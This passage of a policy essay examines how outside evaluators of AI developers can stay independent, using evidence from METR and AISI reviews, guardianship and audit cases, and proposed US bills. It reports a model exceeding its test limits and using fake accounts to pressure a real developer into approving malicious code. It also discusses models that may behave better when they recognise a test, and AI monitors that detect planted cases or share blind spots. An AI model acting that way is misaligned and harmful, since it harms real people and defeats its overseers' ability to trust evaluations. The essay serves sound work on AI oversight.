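*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) is the best example of criticism from a dependent position. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report, and Anthropic could redact or veto their review. It redacted nothing, and its feedback led to small wording changes and an improvement in method but did not change the conclusions.

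The three reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", where misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to believe its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

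The reviewers criticised the company despite their severe exposure. That is good evidence about this review but weaker evidence about the arrangement, because if Anthropic had vetoed the review, the public might never have known it existed. Case reports of theft similarly leave out the thefts that nobody detected.

Anthropic has since changed its terms. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it promises a METR team access like an employee's and says METR will publish its risk assessments. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that the team has six members who use company hardware and work space, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

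Anthropic also set a standard of independence, under which evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Borrowed laptops and desks strain that standard a little. A greater concern is that another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, has a commercial partnership with Anthropic, announced in December 2025. Auditors commonly face the same pressure when they also sell services to a client, and nothing published shows that the partnership has softened a finding.

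METR had better access for the next review, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic supplied a private version of its report and extensive other data. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. After reviewing what it received, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

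*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private reports on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public report put the gain at "not yet by a factor of 2." The private report gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. The public statement was not false, but without an outsider who had read both reports, its readers could not have known how close the figure was to two.

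Evidence from other developers is thinner. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined whether AI agents inside the companies might act against them. According to METR's posts, reproduced in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies let it test internal models and read their chains of thought, the working text a model produces before it answers. Each company received a private report and could approve which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but none had editorial control. METR added that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise. Because these four companies agreed to take part, the assessment is weak evidence about developers that did not.

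A government evaluator has less reason to worry about being invited back. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a public body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a cybersecurity exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

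The report was also awkward for the institute, which had deliberately switched on internet access for the test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published alongside a separate investigation by the institute, the institute no longer does this as standard. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute publicly disagree about why newer models behaved better. Their training may have improved, or they may have recognised that they were being tested. The second possibility makes good test results less reassuring, so an evaluator under the company's control would be unlikely to leave the question open. But the institute cannot order a developer to withdraw a model.

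### Does reputation keep evaluators honest?

An evaluator depends mainly on its credibility. If METR hid a serious finding and an employee or a later incident exposed it, the organisation could lose its donors, its staff and the trust of other developers' critics. Publishing its judgements makes exposure more likely, because other researchers can compare them with what the model later does. METR also publishes the restrictions on its work, so readers can discount its findings when the terms are poor. Its criticisms of Anthropic in May, October and November 2026 are what we would expect if this pressure works.

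Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR does not work well enough as a check because it is too small, is not independent, and has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. On independence, he quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would generally have to step aside.

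He wrote a month before Anthropic announced the new access terms. Those terms end the veto over METR's risk analysis, but METR's access still depends on an agreement with the company. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors do not need the bank's permission.

An evaluator also has a reputation with the public, which values strictness, and another with developers, which may prefer a lenient evaluator if they can choose, as Gujarat's factories did. A reputation for leniency may count for less with AI companies than with textile plants, because AI companies are under more public scrutiny and choosing an obviously weak evaluator would embarrass them. It probably counts for more with firms that do little of their work in public.

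Developers and evaluators also have very different amounts at stake. Suppose an adverse finding would cost a developer $500 million in delayed sales, and exposure would cost an evaluator $50 million in lost donations and work. Under the rule for bribed examiners, D / (D + M), deterring a cover-up would then require a 500 / 550, or 91 percent, chance of exposure. This assumes that the developer could pass most of its gain to the evaluator, which is hard to do with a nonprofit whose staff took the job because they worry about AI. The developer could more quietly threaten to end the evaluator's access, which requires no payment.

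Nobody appears to have documented an outside evaluator of AI suppressing a finding in return for money or access. But the published disagreements have had fairly minor consequences for the developer. In both of its autumn 2026 reviews, METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe was low. Evaluators' concern for their reputation has not yet been tested by a harder case, such as a finding that would stop a profitable model weeks before a company sells its shares.

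## What the evidence implies for designing AI oversight

Guardianship courts, pollution regulators and village governments have struggled with monitors who depend on the people they check. Their experience supports eight rules for designing AI oversight, but the evidence for them ranges from randomised trials to a few court cases.

| Rule | Main finding behind it | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
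| The overseen party neither picks nor pays the monitor | False passes fell by about four fifths when Gujarat's factories stopped choosing and paying their auditors | Strong: a randomised trial, supported by Italy's lottery for town auditors, though the trial changed four things at once |
| Evidence comes straight from the source | A North Carolina lawyer gave a court an invented bank balance, and prosecutors say Oveross altered bank statements | Weak to moderate: cases show that it happens, not how often |
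| Checking continues after appointment | The certainty of an audit cut missing money on Indonesian road projects from 27.7 to 19.2 percent | Fairly strong: a randomised trial, with a borderline result for the road alone |
| Someone must act on findings by a deadline | Minnesota judges acted on 28 of 139 suspected losses | Moderate: a direct count from one state, but many of the findings were not theft |
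| Whoever makes the decisions does not also hold what can be taken | Japan's reported misconduct cases fell by 79 percent as locked accounts spread | Weak to moderate: other things changed too, and the first drop came too early |
| The monitor faces planted cases | Two invented applicants got through all four guardian certification schemes that GAO tried | Weak: GAO chose schemes it expected to fool, and the case for routine planting is mostly theory |
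| Removals go on a record that others can see | A Minnesota conservator exploited clients in three counties that had no reliable way to warn one another | Weak: a few cases |
| The weakest party and outsiders can complain | Comment forms reduced missing money in Indonesia only when they bypassed the neighbourhood heads | Moderate: a randomised test, but invitations to meetings did little |

### Two bills and a research proposal

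Some of these rules already appear in proposals for AI. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would require some developers to retain an independent verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess whether they were keeping the risk of catastrophe acceptably low. It would apply to developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. The bill has sponsors from both parties and was pending in a House committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports it. Illinois legislators had already passed a bill requiring independent audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

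The Anthropic draft bill that Politico published in October also relies on outside evaluators but does not license them. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). The text was unfinished, with an empty section for findings and blanks for some of the penalties (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*). Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft left out some things the company would like to see in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

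The most detailed research proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). It proposes that private auditors with deep access to confidential information check the safety and security claims of leading developers. It defines four levels of assurance. The lowest matches current best practice, and at the highest an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible. Several of the authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, so they have a stake in the field's growth.

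### Who picks and pays the evaluator

Applied to outside evaluators, the rule against picking and paying one's own overseer would mean that a public body assigns them and pays them from a levy on developers. Neither bill goes that far. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer chooses a licensed verifier. Under the Anthropic draft, a developer may pay its evaluators as long as the payment does not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

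That condition doesn't remove the main pressure on evaluators, because a developer doesn't have to pay extra for a favorable report if it can hire someone else next time. Suppose an evaluator earns $5 million per assessment and does two a year for one developer. If the developer drops the evaluator after a critical report, the evaluator loses $50 million of income over five years, even though no payment depended on a result.

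Supporters of licensing hope that competition will improve evaluators' work. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, welcomed the FRONTIER Act as the start of a competitive market. King, a fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, prefers licensing to writing technical standards into law because it lets the methods change with the technology. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, quoted by Hashim, expects the unlicensed evaluators in Anthropic's draft to compete on price and on being "the least bothersome".

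Licensing would exclude the worst evaluators, but Gujarat's experience suggests it would not remove the pressure on the rest. The state certified and rotated its auditors, and they still passed many factories that exceeded legal limits. Competition to satisfy the company being assessed is harmful, but evaluators could usefully compete to satisfy the body that assigns them.

Legal scholars who study human oversight have reached similar conclusions from democratic theory. They argue for "institutionalised distrust", which means designing a role on the assumption that whoever fills it may be incompetent or have bad motives. Juries and fixed terms of office are examples. One principle is to rotate auditors so that developers cannot win them over. The scholars acknowledge that a newly assigned auditor may know less about the system, much as an Italian auditor drawn by lot might know less about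 the town.

Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and standard contracts that would stop companies shopping for lenient auditors. On payment, they call only for urgent work on alternatives to having the company pay its auditor.

A levy would be affordable. If eight developers each had two $5 million assessments a year, the levy would raise $80 million a year. Each developer's $10 million share would be about 0.3 percent of the $3.3 billion a year that a company must spend on AI to come under the FRONTIER Act. The bigger problem is that a public body would have to judge evaluators' skills well enough to assign them sensibly.

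### Direct evidence and separate custody

An evaluator that reads only what a developer selects is like a judge who reads only a guardian's own accounting. The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers access, on request, to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would require them to report any material limit on that access. But an evaluator can't request a record it doesn't know exists, just as a court can't ask a bank for statements on an account nobody has mentioned.

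Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time of the events and truly independent verification. As one remedy, the developer's systems could copy each log entry, as they create it, to storage that staff can add to but not change, and the evaluator could read the log directly. The evaluator would also need to check that every system was sending its entries, since Oveross allegedly hid money in a second set of accounts.

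Direct access is a security risk, because each additional reader gives someone another way to steal trade secrets or the model itself. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few auditors could read the most sensitive material on company premises, or that AI could summarise what the company can't share. But if the developer's own model writes the summary, the evaluator is again getting the evidence through the party under review.

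Separating decisions from custody applies most directly to AI agents and the monitors that block their actions. An agent could decide that it needs to send a file or change a database, while a separate system holds the passwords and internet connection and releases them only for approved tasks. This would limit the damage if someone misled the agent or its monitor failed, just as a locked trust limits what a dishonest guardian can take.

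Requiring approval for some actions would also slow the work. If a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day and 0.5 percent need approval, someone has to approve 500 a day. At two minutes each, that is full-time work for two people. Japan's family courts often take days to release money from a locked account, which would be far too slow for software. An automatic system could approve routine requests, but it would need checking too.

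The rule is harder to apply to the developer itself. A Japanese trust bank can refuse to release savings because it holds them, but a developer holds its own models. A government order to stop using one would work only if the company obeyed or a court enforced it.

### Continuing checks and a duty to act

Both bills would require checks to continue after the first assessment. Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would report at least every six months, and evaluators under the Anthropic draft would assess models every 180 days. A developer that changes its model every six weeks would release about four versions between reports. The FRONTIER Act partly covers this gap by requiring a new report within seven days if the verifier decides that an earlier finding no longer holds. Brundage and colleagues would go further, with automated monitoring and audit conclusions that expire when their assumptions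 stop being true. Ongoing checking takes money and staff, and Minnesota's auditors had to scale back their checks because they could not keep up with new accountings.

The deadlines in the FRONTIER Act would prevent some of the kinds of delay seen in Minnesota, where 11 suspected losses never reached a hearing. The verifier would send its report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer could not hold it back. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response to the verifier, which would have another seven to give an opinion on whether it was adequate. The developer would have to send the department this opinion, with a summary of the main findings, within 30 days of receiving the report.

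These deadlines apply only to replies. The department would write the rules on when a company must correct a fault. A developer that missed a deadline could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. If an honest reply would cost it $500 million in delayed sales, it could stay silent for 500 days before the penalty for that violation reached the same amount. The Attorney General could also ask a court to make it comply.

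The bills differ most on who could stop a dangerous model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model directly. The Anthropic draft would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal court, which could suspend the model for an initial 45 days. The risk would have to be imminent and threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026).

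Under the Anthropic draft, the court would not defer to the evaluators and would have to consider the harm a suspension would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode, quoted by Hashim, objects that the draft does not also tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. Court review does protect a company from an official with a grudge, and the Hashim article suggests that fear of such officials shaped the draft. But Minnesota's experience suggests that adding a decision-maker creates another point where a finding can stall.

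A regulator should also have to decide by a deadline, even if it decides to do nothing, and publish its reasons. The deadline may make officials hurry. Some courts already reward judges for closing guardianship cases quickly, and a regulator judged only on meeting deadlines could learn to dismiss difficult findings on the last day.

### Planted cases

A company that uses AI to score loan applications could test its human reviewer by secretly inserting one wrong score each working day, or about 20 a month. A reviewer who misses one error in seven would still catch all 20 about 5 percent of the time, so a month of testing can expose serious neglect but not smaller lapses. The company must use fictional applications or correct the scores afterwards, so that no real applicant loses a loan.

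The EU's AI Act leaves unclear who should pay for such tests. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for preventing over-reliance on AI between the system's maker and the organisation using it. The regulator or an outside tester would have to plant the errors, since an employer that benefits from fast approvals has little reason to make the test hard.

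Somebody should also re-check evaluators' work. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of American public companies, with the power to withdraw accreditation. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could order an additional assessment to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings. If officials ordered these assessments only when they were already suspicious, the assessments would be much less useful than Gujarat's routine re-checks, because evaluators could predict which reports nobody would check.

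### Records and complaints

The FRONTIER Act would require Commerce to revoke a verifier's licence if a material change compromised the verifier's independence from the AI industry. It would also require revocation if models the verifier had assessed failed to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer did not make. This exception gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems, but it may also lead them to list every conceivable weakness, like an examiner who flags every file. Developers would then have trouble telling which warnings matter.

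Future clients and other regulators need to be able to see which evaluators have had their approval revoked, and why. The record should also include evaluators that resigned during an investigation, because California's confidentiality rules hide the circumstances when fiduciaries resign this way. A published accusation can ruin an honest evaluator, so evaluators should have a right to reply and to have mistakes corrected. Companies should publish which AI monitors they have withdrawn and why, since other companies may be using the same model.

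The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public report serious incidents confidentially to the Commerce Department, which would have to review every report from a developer but could choose whether to review one from the public. That gives priority to the party with the most reason to minimise an incident. An engineer who has seen a monitor fail, or a job applicant who suspects that a system rejected her because of her age, should be able to get an answer too. A settlement with Leyla Zabih prevented a Bay Area family from reporting her to the licensing bureau, and contracts should not be able to block complaints about AI systems in the same way.

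Many complaints would be mistaken or about something else. If a regulator received 13,000 a year, about as many as the Office of the Public Guardian in England and Wales, and a first reading took half an hour each, sorting them would take about four full-time staff. The investigations would take far longer.

### One evaluator under both systems

Calder, an invented developer, is about to release a new model. Calder uses an AI monitor to stop the model from using passwords that nobody gave it, but the monitor lets 12 of every 100 attempts through. Tern, an invented nonprofit evaluator, has the skills to discover this flaw.

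Under present practice, Calder invites Tern eight weeks before release and they agree on what Tern will examine. Calder offers test results and interviews but only a summary of its internal logs. If Tern insists on the logs and finds the flaw, it shows Calder a draft of its review. Calder suggests changes and removes one passage as confidential, and Tern notes the removal in the published version. Calder promises improvements and releases the model on schedule, and no one has to check whether it made the improvements. Tern lives on donations and would lose no income if Calder did not invite it back, but it may still worry about that.

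Under the eight rules, a public body assigns Tern and pays it from the levy. Tern reads the logs directly and plants 100 attempts. It sends its report to Calder and the regulator on the same day. Calder replies within 14 days, and the regulator must decide by day 45. A second evaluator repeats a fifth of Tern's tests. A separate system holds the passwords, so most of the 12 attempts that get past the monitor fail. An engineer at Calder reports near misses that never reached the logs, and Tern extends its tests to cover them.

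The chance that oversight corrects the flaw is the product of four chances, as in the deterrence formula. The values below are invented.

| Step | Present practice | Eight rules |
|---|---|---|
| An outside evaluator examines the model | 0.8 | 1 |
| It sees the records that would reveal the flaw | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| It recognises the flaw | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Someone makes Calder correct it | 0.25 | 0.75 |
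| All four | 0.08 | 0.54 |

With these values, compulsory assessment alone would raise the total only from 0.08 to 0.10. Direct access alone would raise it to about 0.14, and a duty to act alone to 0.24. A government that can make only one reform should strengthen the weakest step. Under present practice that is probably the last one, acting on the findings, because a developer can accept a critical review and still release its model.

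Even if Calder's monitor worked perfectly, the rules could delay the release by several weeks, and more outsiders would know Calder's secrets. Tern might also understand Calder's systems less well than an evaluator Calder had worked with for years, which would lower the third chance. If that chance fell from 0.8 to 0.6, the total under the rules would be about 0.41, still five times the figure under present practice.

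### When the monitor is an AI

Planted cases are more useful for testing AI monitors than for testing people, because a monitor can repeat a test thousands of times, while a bank's reviewer can check only so many applications in a day. If a monitor misses one dangerous action in a thousand, a developer could run 3,000 planted cases overnight and would have about a 95 percent chance of exposing at least one miss. The developer could also test a change to the monitor before using it, which no court can do with a new examiner.

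Planted cases overstate a monitor's performance if it can recognise them as tests. Suppose a monitor recognises 80 percent of planted cases and always flags those, but flags only half of all other dangerous actions. It would catch 90 percent of planted cases but only 50 percent of real ones. Testers can make recognition harder by altering real records instead of inventing new ones. They also need other evidence, such as whether the monitor missed incidents that staff or outsiders discovered. The complaint route and direct access to logs therefore become more important as monitors get better at recognising tests.

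A second AI monitor may also have the same weaknesses as the first. If two monitors each miss 10 of 100 dangerous actions and their mistakes are unrelated, about one action gets past both. If eight of the ten misses are the same, eight get past both. The overseen party should not pick its monitor here either, but an outside choice is no improvement if the outsider picks a copy of the same model. The monitor should come from a different developer or work in a different way, such as by applying fixed rules about which files an agent may open.

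Money and careers probably have no direct effect on an AI monitor, so bribing it or threatening it with a fine would be pointless. The rule about pay applies to the people who train, instruct and replace it. A developer annoyed by false alarms can raise the alarm threshold without paying anyone, and outsiders should be able to see a record of that change. Removing a bad monitor would not deter other monitors, but publishing the removal would warn other companies that rely on it.

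Locked custody still applies despite all of these differences, because it works whether an AI system is malicious, mistaken or being tricked. But it gives no protection if the same AI system both requests and approves the release of a password.

### A public that can complain

Lorna cannot read a bank statement or dismiss her conservator, whereas most people affected by AI can read a report, vote, sue or change products, so the two situations are only loosely comparable. But the public lacks information. Even a capable applicant can't object to a flawed score if the bank never tells her that it used AI. All the guardianship rules that provide information therefore still apply to AI, and complaints should work better than they do in guardianship because more people can make them.

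The case for restricting an AI agent's access is weaker when a capable adult is the only person at risk. Someone who lets an agent manage her calendar and small purchases may prefer convenience to a second approval, just as many older people choose a power of attorney over court supervision. The case remains strong when the agent could harm people who never agreed to use it.

The comparison between AI regulators and judges is closer than the one between the public and Lorna. Judges, like regulators, are not incapacitated, yet they approved accountings that left out large payments, usually because they relied on the party's own reports, were overworked or knew the party well. AI regulators face the same pressures, so the rules on evidence, deadlines and re-checks apply to them with little change.

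### Driving off honest monitors

Strict rules can leave too few people to do the work. Many of the people who understand advanced models have worked for the companies that make them. Suppose 300 people could lead an assessment, and 200 of them left an AI company within the last two years. A two-year waiting period would leave 100. If each assessment needed ten of them for six months, they could do 20 a year. Assessing eight developers twice a year would take 16 of those, leaving four for smaller companies and re-checks. Governments should test waiting periods and licence conditions against numbers like these before setting them.

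To keep verifiers in the market, the FRONTIER Act protects them from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. The exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which a victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. The protection encourages honest firms to take the work, but it also reduces what a dishonest firm could lose.

Suppose hiding a finding is worth $500 million to the developer. Under the earlier rule for bribed examiners, if a verifier stands to lose $500 million in lawsuits and lost business, outsiders must re-check half of its clean reports to deter a cover-up. If the verifier has immunity and can lose only a licence worth $100 million, they must re-check 83 percent. A government that grants immunity should therefore spend more on re-checks.

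Some of the rules place little burden on an honest evaluator. Direct access to logs saves it from arguing over what it may see, deadlines for the developer save it from chasing replies, and payment from a levy gives it a steadier income. Licensing, planted tests and public records of removal are more likely to deter honest evaluators, so they should be introduced gradually and with a right of appeal.

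The number of verifiers also determines whether a regulator can carry out its threats. If the market depended heavily on one verifier, the Commerce Department might hesitate to revoke its licence, like the judge who cannot remove an agency that looks after eighty people. The FRONTIER Act would require GAO to report every year on the number of verifiers, their capacity and their independence, which would at least reveal the problem. A public evaluation team with spare capacity could take over a revoked firm's assessments at short notice.
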